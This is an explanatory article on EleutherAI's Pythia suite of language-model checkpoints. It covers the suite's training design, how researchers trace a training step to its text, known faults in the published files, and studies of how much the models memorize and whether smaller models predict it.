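# Pythia: a public suite of language-model checkpoints for studying training and memorization

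## What Pythia is and why researchers wanted it

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published in 2023 for researchers to study. The models continue English text tolerably well, though better models for that already existed. EleutherAI's contribution was a record of training that includes 154 copies of each model, saved from the start of training to the end, along with the training text and the order in which the model processed it. A researcher who finds an ability or defect in the final copy can check earlier copies to see when it appeared, then look up which text the model had processed by then.

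Before Pythia, few people could study how language models develop during training. In *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the suite, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) observed that earlier work on the subject had relied overwhelmingly on models or checkpoints that were not public.

### How pretraining works

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine what the function computes. The original Pythia models range from about 70 million parameters to about 12 billion. All the models are transformers, the same broad design as OpenAI's GPT-3. They pass text through a stack of layers, each with an attention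 part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately.

Pretraining is the long first phase of a model's training. The parameters start out as random numbers. The training program feeds in real text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the loss:

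loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens predicted, and p is the probability the model gave to the true token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that rated them all equally likely would have a loss of about 10.8, and an untrained model starts near that value.

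The program lowers the loss through small updates called steps. At each step, it takes a batch of text, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. In Pythia, a batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so every step uses 2,097,152 tokens. An epoch is one full pass through the collection of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. It can be used as a model, though early checkpoints perform poorly.

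The two main sources of randomness in a training run are the starting values of the weights and the shuffling of the text. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. Changing only the seed therefore repeats the experiment with different random choices. The original Pythia models use seed 1234, the default in EleutherAI's training software.

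After pretraining, the makers of commercial chatbots train them further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Pythia's models are only pretrained, so they continue whatever text a user gives them.

### What outsiders had in 2022

GPT-3 was the best-known language model when EleutherAI was planning the suite, and outsiders could reach it only through a paid interface. Biderman and colleagues say that OpenAI restricted the research its customers could do, and that the models behind the interface were similar but not identical to those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Outsiders could only estimate the models' sizes. Researchers could send text in and get text back, which was enough to study the models' behaviour but nearly useless for studying how that behaviour came about.

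Meta's AI laboratory had already tried to widen access to large language models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued that keeping full access inside a few well-funded laboratories held back work on bias, toxicity and robustness. They released models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and offered a 175-billion-parameter one to researchers on request. Anyone could now examine a fairly large finished model, but Meta did not publish the combined training text, which drew on books, news, Reddit conversations and parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's public text collection. At least one research team had used intermediate OPT checkpoints, but according to Biderman and colleagues, fewer than ten were publicly available, for only three of the model sizes.

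Zhang and colleagues manually restarted training of the largest OPT model at least 35 times over two months because of hardware failures, and changed the learning rate partway through when the loss shot up. Batches ranged from half a million tokens for the smallest models to four million for some of the larger ones. Two OPT models of different sizes therefore also differ in how Meta trained them, so a difference between their results has more than one possible cause.

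BLOOM came closer to what researchers studying training needed. BigScience, a year-long international research workshop, built this 176-billion-parameter model and several smaller ones. *BLOOM* (2022) describes their training data, a 1.61-terabyte text collection called ROOTS that covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages. BigScience released a large initial subset of ROOTS, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023). Researchers could apply for the rest, with no promise that the full collection would stay available. When training went wrong, the BLOOM team rewound the run and skipped the offending sequences without documenting which ones. The models therefore trained on slightly different data in slightly different orders, and nobody outside the team can reconstruct the differences.

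That left EleutherAI's own earlier models, which people call GPT-Neo after the first of them. The models and their training text were public, but EleutherAI had built them at different times with different code. They differed in tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), architecture, and the setup and order of their data. Biderman and colleagues say these models do not form a suite, although researchers commonly used them as one. Carlini and colleagues did so in 2022 when they measured how memorization grows with model size, and they said repeatedly that nothing more suitable was available. If the larger GPT-Neo model memorizes more, size is the likely reason, but the data or their order could have contributed.

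The comparison in the Pythia paper also takes in GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and T5, a family of models from Google. This table gives its main entries:

| Suite | Public models | Public training text | Checkpoints | Smallest and largest model | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | no | 1 | 124M, 1.5B | 4 |
| GPT-3 | partly | no | 1 | Ada, DaVinci (OpenAI's product names) | 4 |
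| GPT-Neo | yes | yes | 30 | 125M, 20B | 6 |
| OPT | yes | no | 2 | 125M, 175B | 9 |
| T5 | yes | yes | 1 | 60M, 11B | 5 |
| BLOOM | yes | partly | 8 | 560M, 176B | 5 |
| Pythia | yes | yes | 154 | 70M, 12B | 8 |

The checkpoint column gives the number of checkpoints for whichever model in each suite has the fewest. This strict rule puts suites at a disadvantage if they saved many checkpoints of one model and few of another. Pythia's developers also chose the criteria for the comparison. Pythia is well behind OPT and BLOOM in size, the measure that mattered most to the industry.

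### Three requirements, and the suite that met them

Biderman and colleagues wanted a suite that met three conditions. The first was public access to both the models and their training text. The second was a known training history, which they called training provenance. This required intermediate checkpoints, a documented procedure, the same data order for every model, and a way to link each checkpoint to the exact text it had been trained on. The third was consistency across scale, which required models whose sizes spanned several orders of magnitude and which shared the same design decisions.

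A researcher would need all three at once to study, for example, whether a model answers questions about a person more reliably when that person's name is common in its training text. Counting the name requires the text. Finding out when the effect sets in requires checkpoints and a count of how often the name had appeared by each one. If the effect turns up only in large models, it is hard to attribute to size unless the small models trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia is the only suite in the table that meets all of these requirements.

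EleutherAI trained two versions of each of eight model sizes, one on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, to match GPT-3 and OPT. EleutherAI saved checkpoints at step 0 (the random weights before training), at every power of two from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the start of training.

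| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Layers | Peak learning rate | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 0.0010 | 510 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 0.0006 | 1,030 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 0.0003 | 2,540 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 0.0003 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 0.0002 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 0.00016 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 0.00012 | 33,500 |
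| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 0.00012 | 72,300 |

The two versions also differ in how many times the models go through the data. Every model trains on 300 billion tokens. The standard Pile has 334 billion, so the standard models stop just short of one epoch. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so the deduplicated models train for about one and a half epochs and begin repeating text at roughly step 99,000. Biderman and colleagues see this as an opportunity to compare checkpoints from before and after the repetition begins, and they found no sign that the second pass lowered benchmark scores. But differences between a standard model and its deduplicated counterpart at the end of training could come from the extra half-epoch as well as from deduplication.

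The team also deliberately chose an English collection. It felt that it knew what was in the Pile, but not what was in the large multilingual collections. The Pile was already in wide use, and the team had no multilingual evaluation tools to match its English ones.

### Uniformity before performance

Laboratories usually tune each model for best performance, and the best settings for a small model are not the best for a large one. If every size has its own settings, a difference between small and large models may come from the settings rather than their size. Biderman and colleagues therefore held as much as possible fixed and accepted weaker models where necessary.

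Researchers usually trained small models with small batches, believing that large ones would keep them from training properly. EleutherAI used the same two-million-token batch for every Pythia model, four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters, and didn't have this problem. The larger batch could also be spread over more processors. The 70M model trained on 32 of them, while GPT-3's batch size would have allowed four.

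The models also share one architecture. In every Pythia layer, the attention and feedforward parts process the same input in parallel, whereas in the older design the feedforward part runs after the attention part. The parallel design trains faster and was becoming common in the largest models. The usual advice was to avoid it below about six billion parameters, but EleutherAI used it at every size.

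A transformer uses one table of numbers to turn each incoming token into a vector, the embedding, and another to turn the final vector into a score for every token. Many models save memory by using the same table for both. Pythia uses separate tables, or "untied" embeddings, because earlier work suggested that this makes a model's internal computations easier to interpret. In the smallest original model, only about 19 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside these tables. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the smaller count in most analyses. Until January 2023, EleutherAI gave the models names close to that count, so the "19M" model in some early work is now called 70M.

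The team expected the uniform training recipe to hurt the smaller models' performance, and was surprised when they scored about as well as OPT models of the same size. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because OPT was trained on a different mixture of text. If the Pile is the better collection, it could have masked a handicap from the recipe. Ruling that out would require training a second set of small models on the Pile, tuned in the usual way.

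The models also differ in more than parameter count. The peak learning rate falls as the models grow, as is normal practice. Depth does not rise steadily with size. The 1B model has 16 layers, fewer than the 410M model's 24, but it is twice as wide. If behavior changes unexpectedly between those two sizes, a researcher cannot attribute the change to parameter count alone.

### Who made it, and with whose computers

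EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. By early 2023 it had become a non-profit institute, and its interests had moved towards interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Stella Biderman conceived and led the Pythia project and Hailey Schoelkopf trained the models. Their eleven co-authors included people at universities in Britain, India and the Netherlands.

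Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computers, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied some of the capacity for evaluation. Training one model of each size took 136,070 hours on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. More than half of that went into the 12B model, which used 256 processors for about twelve days, while the 70M model used 32 for about sixteen hours. The whole project took 544,280 A100-hours, four times the amount for one set, because EleutherAI trained the models on two versions of the text and retrained the entire suite after finding inconsistencies in its first release.

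Cost is also why each model in the original release was trained only once. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs with different seeds, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, which they called "ruinously expensive". They decided that one copy of each model was the best use of their resources.

According to the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Pythia's purpose is research on interpretability, learning dynamics, and ethics and transparency. On its *Pythia* page at Hugging Face, which hosts the models, EleutherAI calls it the first suite of large language models designed specifically for scientific research. Other projects followed Pythia's example, including *OLMo* (2024), which released more than 500 checkpoints along with its training text.

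Some researchers began using Pythia before the suite was finished. In *basic facts about language models during training*, a team at the AI company Conjecture plotted the distribution of weights at successive checkpoints in an early release of the five smallest models. The weights started out in a bell curve. At around step 20,000, the weights in parts of the attention layers shifted to a distribution with far more extreme values in every model size the team examined. One of Pythia's designers replied that this was exactly the kind of work the suite was for, and asked whether the team planned to add the larger models.

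Other users wanted smaller models. In November 2023 EleutherAI added models of 14 and 31 million parameters, which it had trained on the standard Pile. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, had asked for them because they were interested in scaling sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features at a time. Researchers hope that a person can make sense of each feature. Both new models have six layers, like the 70M model, but are much narrower, with vectors of 128 and 256 numbers instead of 512.

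## How a training step is traced to its text, and the known faults

EleutherAI published Pythia's training text as the training program received it, already split into tokens and shuffled, so researchers do not have to rebuild the order from the Pile. In the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI advises against rebuilding it because only the published files are guaranteed to have the original order.

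### From a step to its text

The pre-shuffled text comes in standard and deduplicated versions. A researcher downloads one version in pieces and runs a script that joins them into one file of token numbers. A second script, the batch viewer, saves every batch between a chosen first and last training step. Pythia's tokenizer then turns the numbers back into text.

Each sequence in the batch viewer's output has 2,049 tokens, one more than the models' sequence length. Hailey Schoelkopf, who trained the models, explained to the GitHub user prakharg24 that the first token serves only as input and the last 2,048 are the targets for the loss. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has repackaged the deduplicated version in a format that is easier to handle. EleutherAI provides separate order files for the extra seeds and links to them from pages such as *pythia 160m seed1*.

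Finding the steps that contained a particular phrase takes more work, because the batch viewer retrieves text by step. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built an index that maps eight-token strings to batches. The index took 1.4 terabytes, even though it covered only a sample of the text from the first 100,000 batches.

Their paper also provides an independent check on the published order, although they wanted something else: a way for a developer to prove that another model derives from its own. A language model tends to give slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from early on. Its probabilities therefore carry a faint trace of the order. The test measures that trace as a rank correlation:

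ρ = correlation between [log p(xᵢ) − log q(xᵢ)] and tᵢ

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the tested model assigns to training sequence xᵢ, and tᵢ is the sequence's position in training. The probability q(xᵢ) comes from a reference model with a different training order. Subtracting log q(xᵢ) removes much of the variation caused by some text being easier to predict.

The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but with up to a million short sequences they were far stronger than chance would produce. The deduplicated 6.9B model tended to assign higher probabilities to sequences that came later in the published deduplicated order. The standard 6.9B model, which trained in another order, showed almost no correlation with it. An unrelated order could not have produced that difference, so the files for the deduplicated 6.9B model are broadly right. The test cannot confirm individual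 positions, because an error of a few batches would hardly change the correlation.

### One sequence, worked through

Take sequence number 50,000,000, counting from 0. With 1,024 sequences to a batch,

50,000,000 = 48,828 × 1,024 + 128

so the sequence is in batch 48,828, at position 128, again counting from 0. The checkpoint for step N holds the weights after batches 0 to N − 1. The sequence could first affect the weights at step 48,829, and EleutherAI saved no checkpoint there. The nearest ones are at steps 48,000 and 49,000. If θ stands for the weights and u(t) for the update the program made from batch t, the difference between them is

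θ(49,000) − θ(48,000) = u(48,000) + u(48,001) + … + u(48,999)

The sequence enters this sum through u(48,828), which also reflects the other 1,023 sequences in its batch. The whole interval covers 1,024,000 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If the model predicts the sequence better at step 49,000 than at step 48,000, the improvement may come from any of these sequences. The researcher needs comparable text from outside the interval to estimate how much the model would have improved without training on the sequence.

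A sequence's position between checkpoints also matters, because its effect could fade during the updates before the next checkpoint. The program made another 171 updates after batch 48,828, while a sequence in batch 48,000 would have been followed by 999.

The early checkpoints are closer together. Sequence 10,000 is in batch 9, between the checkpoints for steps 8 and 16, which are only 8,192 sequences apart, but the model has hardly learned anything by then. From step 1,000 onwards the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far for some questions. For example, the released checkpoints could not show a temporary dip in one skill, so teys7007, in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, retrained the 160M model and saved it every 50 steps through one early stretch. The dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

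### The first release and the rerun

EleutherAI trained the suite twice. In the first release, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about four million tokens, while the others used two million. The learning rate fell during training to a tenth of its starting value in the models up to 2.8B, but to zero in the 6.9B and 12B models. Biderman and colleagues retrained every model with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, added the checkpoints before step 1,000, and replaced the public files on 31 March 2023. They repeated their analyses on the new version, v1, and reported no significant change in the findings.

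The v0 faults matter most for studies that compare model sizes. The 1.4B model received half as many updates as the next smaller and larger models, 1B and 2.8B. Part of the two largest models' late improvement may also come from a learning rate that fell to zero, which usually lowers the loss at the end of a run.

The v0 step numbers can also be misleading. The models with large batches trained for 71,500 steps, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints so that equal names would mean equal amounts of text. For example, the v0 1.4B checkpoint called step1000 is actually from step 500. A study that treats these names as update counts doubles the number of updates for these models, though plots of skill against the amount of text are unaffected.

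The new files took the old names, so an early paper that mentions only "Pythia-1.4B" may be about v0. The download date should show which version was used. EleutherAI kept the old models online under names that end in v0, such as *pythia 12b deduped v0*, and suggests they may be useful for studying the effect of the changes.

### Number formats and missing optimizer states

One difference remained after the rerun: EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bf16 and the others in fp16, both of which are 16-bit number formats. It had first tried fp16 for the 1B model, but late in that run the loss shot up and did not recover, so it switched to bf16. Bf16 covers a much wider range of values than fp16 but stores fewer significant digits.

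The change in number format probably matters little for benchmark scores, but it matters more for studies of extreme weights, rounding or very small updates, where it may explain a difference between the 1B model and its neighbours. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), which studies how well recent changes in the weights predict the next ones, leaves the 1B model out of all its comparisons across sizes. It also reports that the 1B model's public loss record combines three runs, because training restarted. The record for the 410M model combines two runs whose losses differ by up to 0.019 where they overlap, around step 35,000, so a small kink in the curve there is not evidence about learning.

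A more serious limit for anyone who wants to resume training is that EleutherAI offers the optimizer state for download only for the final step. Pythia was trained with Adam, a common method for turning gradients into updates. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The optimizer state consists mainly of two running averages that Adam keeps for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which determine the next update. EleutherAI left out the other steps because the files are large and it expected little demand, but researchers can request them by email.

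Without the optimizer state, outsiders can't exactly repeat the retraining experiment in the Pythia paper, which resumed from a checkpoint and its optimizer state about 10,000 steps before the end. They can load the weights and start Adam with empty averages. With Pythia's settings, less than one percent of the old averages would remain after 100 steps, so losing them directly affects training only briefly. But by then the weights already differ from those in the original run. Comparing such a run with EleutherAI's later checkpoints therefore mixes the effect of the altered text with that of the restart. A fairer comparison would use two runs resumed with empty averages, one on the original text and one on the altered text.

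Even a full optimizer state would not guarantee an identical rerun. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent researcher restarted the deduplicated 70M model from step 0, where there is no optimizer state to lose, with the right text and nearly the original software. The researcher compared the new weights with the published ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.9999 at step 128 but 0.93 at step 1,000. The number of partial sums that each processor added up before an update made the biggest difference. Computers round after each addition, so grouping the same numbers differently changes the total slightly, and training amplifies the discrepancy. The original 2.8B run used 64 processors, and the researcher had at most 16.

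### Wrong and missing checkpoints

The published checkpoint for step 116,000 of the 1B model is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, while those at step 116,000 appear to come from a different run. It is also the only 1B checkpoint that EleutherAI exported differently. The error would produce a single odd point on a plot of a skill over time, but it does more damage in a study of weight changes, where the weights seem to change sharply and then change back. Wang and colleagues had to discard every measurement that used the file, including those at several later steps that included it in their history. They examined seven sizes, from 14M to 1.4B, and reported no other defect of this kind.

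An older Hugging Face thread, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, suggests how the error arose. In it, the user yumpus listed ten missing checkpoints of the 12B model and step 116,000 of the 1B model. A maintainer replied that the 12B files were online and that the 1B file would follow. A separate, late upload would explain why the 1B file was exported differently, and perhaps why its contents are wrong.

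While the 12B files for steps 49,000, 50,000 and 51,000 were missing, the first usable checkpoint after sequence 50,000,000 in the worked example above was at step 52,000, so the interval held about four million sequences. The list of missing files also included the final step of nine models, but this was harmless because the main download for each model holds the same weights.

The project's issue tracker has further reports. The status of each comes from Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, a snapshot apparently from 2024.

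| Report | Status | Studies at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 and 1 have identical weights in all models | Closed | Studies of the very first update |
| 12B steps 4,000 and 32,000 missing | Closed | Studies that need evenly spaced checkpoints |
| Possible error in deduplicated 12B step 32,000 | Closed | Curves of a skill or of weight changes |
| No end-of-document tokens in the pre-shuffled deduplicated text | Open | Counts of documents, or of text by source |
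| No stated way to identify the repeated sequences in the deduplicated run | Open | Studies of single exposures |

An issue can be closed without any file being changed. EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* page lists weights for step 4,000, so that gap is filled. Identical weights at steps 0 and 1 may not be a fault. The learning rate rises over the first 1,430 steps, and if it starts at zero, the first update does not change the weights. In that case, the first batch of 1,024 sequences affected the model only through Adam's running averages.

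Researchers who need an untrained model for comparison should load step 0 rather than let Hugging Face's software create a new one. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau pointed out that the software drew its random starting weights by a very different rule from EleutherAI's. Researchers who compare a trained model with a new one could mistake the effect of this difference for an effect of training.

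The standard 2.8B model has the worst faults. The audit *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes corruption in its three most recent uploads. The main upload stores each checkpoint in more than one file format. In two of these files, every checkpoint has the same weights, which are almost identical to those of the final deduplicated model. In the third, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. A researcher will therefore see either no change during training or the deduplicated model's training, depending on which file the program loads. Any comparison of the standard and deduplicated 2.8B models that uses these files is worthless. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the audit appeared. It is unclear whether earlier studies downloaded sound copies, so their results for this model should be checked against the v0 files, in which the audit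 found no such problem, or against repaired files.

### What the deduplicated models trained on

The deduplicated models began a second pass through the training text at about step 98,700 and covered about 45 percent of it again. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, each pass had its own shuffle, so the second pass went through the text in a different order.

The second pass over the deduplicated data undermines before-and-after comparisons late in training. For example, sequence 120,000,000 in the deduplicated order is in batch 117,187, well into the second pass. The model already trained on that text in the first pass, so the checkpoint just before the batch can't serve as a baseline for unseen text. Counts of memorized text also mix material that appeared once with material that appeared twice. *MoPe* (2023), a study of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training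 data, avoided the problem by using the checkpoint at the end of the first pass.

That remedy fails if a model trained on different text, and one of them probably did. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their order test to the deduplicated 2.8B model, it matched the standard Pile so strongly that the probability of such a match by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The researcher who ran the independent audit then restarted the model's training from step 0 on both versions of the text. The standard version always produced weights slightly closer to the published ones. On one set of eight processors, for example, the distances were 2.72 and 3.00. The 70M model, used as a control, came out closer on the deduplicated text, as it should. The researcher called this "convincing but not conclusive evidence". The order test is much stronger evidence, and the rerun supports it by a different method. Neither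 can show whether EleutherAI used the wrong text in training or uploaded the wrong model afterwards.

If the published 2.8B weights come from the standard Pile, a comparison across the deduplicated suite includes one model trained on different text, in a different order and without a second pass. The Pythia paper's study of word frequency used that suite, so its counts for the 2.8B model may come from the wrong text. *MoPe* also tested a 2.8B model. By step 98,700, a model training on the standard Pile would have covered only about 62 percent of it. In that case, many of the texts that *MoPe* counted as training data could have been new to the model, which would make any detection method look worse than it is.

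The standard models have a smaller problem of the same kind. Their training stopped before the end of a single pass through the Pile, so they were not trained on about a tenth of it. A document can therefore be in the Pile without having been used to train them, and Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count from the published batches instead.

### Access to the Pile

Copyright complaints have made the original Pile harder to rely on. The best-known dispute is over Books3, a set of copyrighted books in the collection. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack in Large Language Models* (2024) notes the reported copyright problems and points to an online version without the affected parts. In its model card for *pythia 70m*, EleutherAI still directs readers to the Pile's official website or a community mirror.

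The reduced version can supply examples of the kinds of text Pythia trained on, but it can't replace the original for tracing. Removing documents changes how the remaining text divides into sequences, so sequence 50,000,000 would no longer contain the same text. Counts of names or facts that appear often in the removed books would also be too low. Exact tracing therefore depends on EleutherAI's tokenized files, which still contain the disputed text in a form anyone can convert back into words.

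## Counting memorized text across checkpoints and model sizes

Because the exact training text is available, a researcher can prompt a Pythia model with the opening of any training sequence and check whether the model has memorized the sequence, meaning that it continues the text word for word. A memorized sequence may contain someone's medical details or a page of a copyrighted book, so a developer would like to know in advance which passages a large model will memorize.

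### A definition based on exact matches

A training sequence is (k, ℓ)-extractable if a model, given its first k tokens, produces the next ℓ tokens exactly. Generation is greedy, which means the program picks the model's most likely token at each position, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Most Pythia studies set both k and ℓ to 32 and call such a sequence 32-extractable. Biderman and colleagues wrote in the Pythia paper that they chose these lengths "largely arbitrarily", because testing every reasonable pair would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models.

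A companion paper by several of the same people uses the same definition. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also gave each sequence a memorization score:

score = (1/32) · Σ 1[gᵢ = sᵢ]

The sum runs over the 32 tokens after the prompt. Here sᵢ is the true token at position i, gᵢ is the generated one, and 1[gᵢ = sᵢ] equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A sequence counts as memorized only if its score is 1. The team tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3 percent of the text, because running a model over all its training text takes about a third as much compute as training it. The standard 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of the sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million.

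The definition is strict enough that it can miss memorized text. A continuation with one changed comma fails, and one extra token near the start shifts every later token out of position, which sharply lowers the score even though a reader would recognize the passage. Each sequence gets only one prompt, although a longer or different one might work where the first 32 tokens do not. Greedy generation also gives only one output, whereas chatbots usually sample each token at random according to its probability. The definition also counts numbered lists and similar text that a model could have continued without ever training on it.

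Papers also use different terms for memorized text. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses "discoverable" for text that a model completes when given its true opening, and "extractable" for a more conservative measure based on what an attack recovers. By these definitions, the Pythia studies count discoverable text.

### Does position in training matter?

The Pythia paper counted memorized sequences to test whether a text's position in the training order affects how likely the model is to memorize it. Several of the authors thought of a transformer as adding new information to an internal space and then reworking the whole space into a better representation. If so, training would have less time to rework text seen late, and the finished model should reproduce that text verbatim more often than text seen early. Developers could then reduce unwanted memorization by moving sensitive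 text to the start of training.

Biderman and colleagues took the finished 12B models, standard and deduplicated, and went through the training sequences in their original order in groups of 512. They counted the memorized sequences in each group. If memorized sequences turn up independently and at a constant average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution:

P(N = n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is both the mean and the variance of the number per group. The team compared the counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution on a quantile plot, which pairs observed and expected counts in order from lowest to highest. The fit was extremely good, and other group sizes gave similar results. The team concluded that training order has little effect on memorization, and that each interval between neighbouring checkpoints contains roughly the same number of memorized sequences.

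A quantile plot is a weak test of that conclusion because it ignores the order of the groups. Shuffling them would leave the plot exactly the same. A trend can show up only indirectly, by spreading the counts more widely than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose the mean is 8 per group, close to 1.62 percent of 512, and the rate rises steadily from 10 percent below the mean at the start of training to 10 percent above it at the end. The variance is then

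8 + 8² · 0.1² / 3 ≈ 8.21

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation and the second comes from the drifting rate. The drift raises the ratio of variance to mean from 1 to only about 1.03. The 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the counts are 2, 4, 8, 13 and 15 with or without the trend, so it wouldn't be visible on the plot.

Comparing the two halves of training directly would reveal the increase. At these rates, the first half would contain about 1.09 million memorized sequences and the second about 1.20 million, a gap roughly 75 times the standard error of about 1,500. The Poisson fit is still evidence against large effects. If the rate rose from 50 percent below the mean to 50 percent above it, the second half would contain 1.67 times as many memorized sequences as the first, and the plot would bend visibly.

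Repeated text makes the result harder to interpret. Most memorized sequences have several copies in the training text, and shuffling scatters the copies throughout the run. The finished model gets the same prompt for an early copy as for a late one, so it reproduces both or neither. The count for such text would stay flat even if models retained recent text better, so a test on sequences that occur only once would be more informative. The order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues relied on a faint effect of recency in Pythia's probabilities. Position in training probably has little effect on exact recall, but the evidence doesn't rule out a modest one.

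The paper's practical advice still holds despite these objections. Changing where sensitive text appears in the training order is unlikely to prevent memorization, so Biderman and colleagues suggest putting it at the start of training, so that a developer can use an early checkpoint to check whether the model is memorizing it.

### Predicting what the 12B model will memorize

That advice helps only if an early checkpoint or a smaller model reliably predicts what the finished large model will memorize. In the companion paper, Biderman and colleagues imagined an engineer who is about to train a large model on text that includes a few passages it must not memorize. The engineer can train a smaller model on the same data first, or pause the large run and test a checkpoint. The sequences that the smaller model or checkpoint has memorized serve as the prediction for the finished model.

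If A is the set of sequences that the cheaper model memorizes and B is the set for the finished model, then

precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Recall matters more to the engineer than precision. Low precision causes false alarms, which might lead the engineer to throw away a cheap model that was fine. But if low recall lets a memorized passage go unflagged, the engineer discovers the problem only after paying for a full run, and the resulting model can leak the passage.

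The table gives both for the standard 12B model. The cost column uses the paper's approximation that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences because the earliest checkpoint had not been trained on any others.

| Predictor | Share of full 12B training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
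| 160M, finished | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 12B after 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
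| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The 12B model memorized nearly every sequence that the 70M model did, and many more. An engineer who used the 1.4B model to predict what the 12B model would memorize would have missed about a million sequences. Even the 6.9B model, which took more than half as much compute to train, missed a fifth of the sequences that the 12B model memorized. A smaller model can therefore identify some passages that a larger one is likely to memorize, but it can't rule out that the larger model will memorize others.

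The earliest checkpoint had already trained on all 23 million sequences it was tested on, but it could reproduce only half of those that the finished model can. The others became extractable later, perhaps because the model trained on more copies of them or got better at predicting similar text. The finished model could no longer reproduce about 8 percent of the sequences that the earliest checkpoint could.

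The best predictor depends on the compute budget. Below about 1 percent of the final run's compute, a larger model with little training gave better recall than a smaller one with more training. Between 1 and 10 percent, model size made no difference at equal compute. Above 10 percent, the smallest model that could use the budget was best. Biderman and colleagues advise engineers to use the smallest possible model from about 1 percent upwards, as long as it trains on no more tokens than the final run, and to place the sensitive text early, but their curves support preferring the smallest model only from about 10 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, they advise against using small models for this task at all because recall is so low.

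An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, so older citations of this paper may be too optimistic. The main result held when the team required an exact match of 64 tokens instead of 32, with recall falling to 0.140 for the 70M model and 0.775 for the 6.9B model. It also held for the deduplicated suite, although the 2.8B figures there are suspect because that model was probably trained on the standard Pile.

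The team had also worried that many memorized sequences might match for 32 tokens and little more. If a model got each token right at a constant rate, scores would tail off and few would be perfect. Instead, the 12B model's scores had a large spike at 1, the perfect score, so the typical memorized passage probably runs well beyond the tested length.

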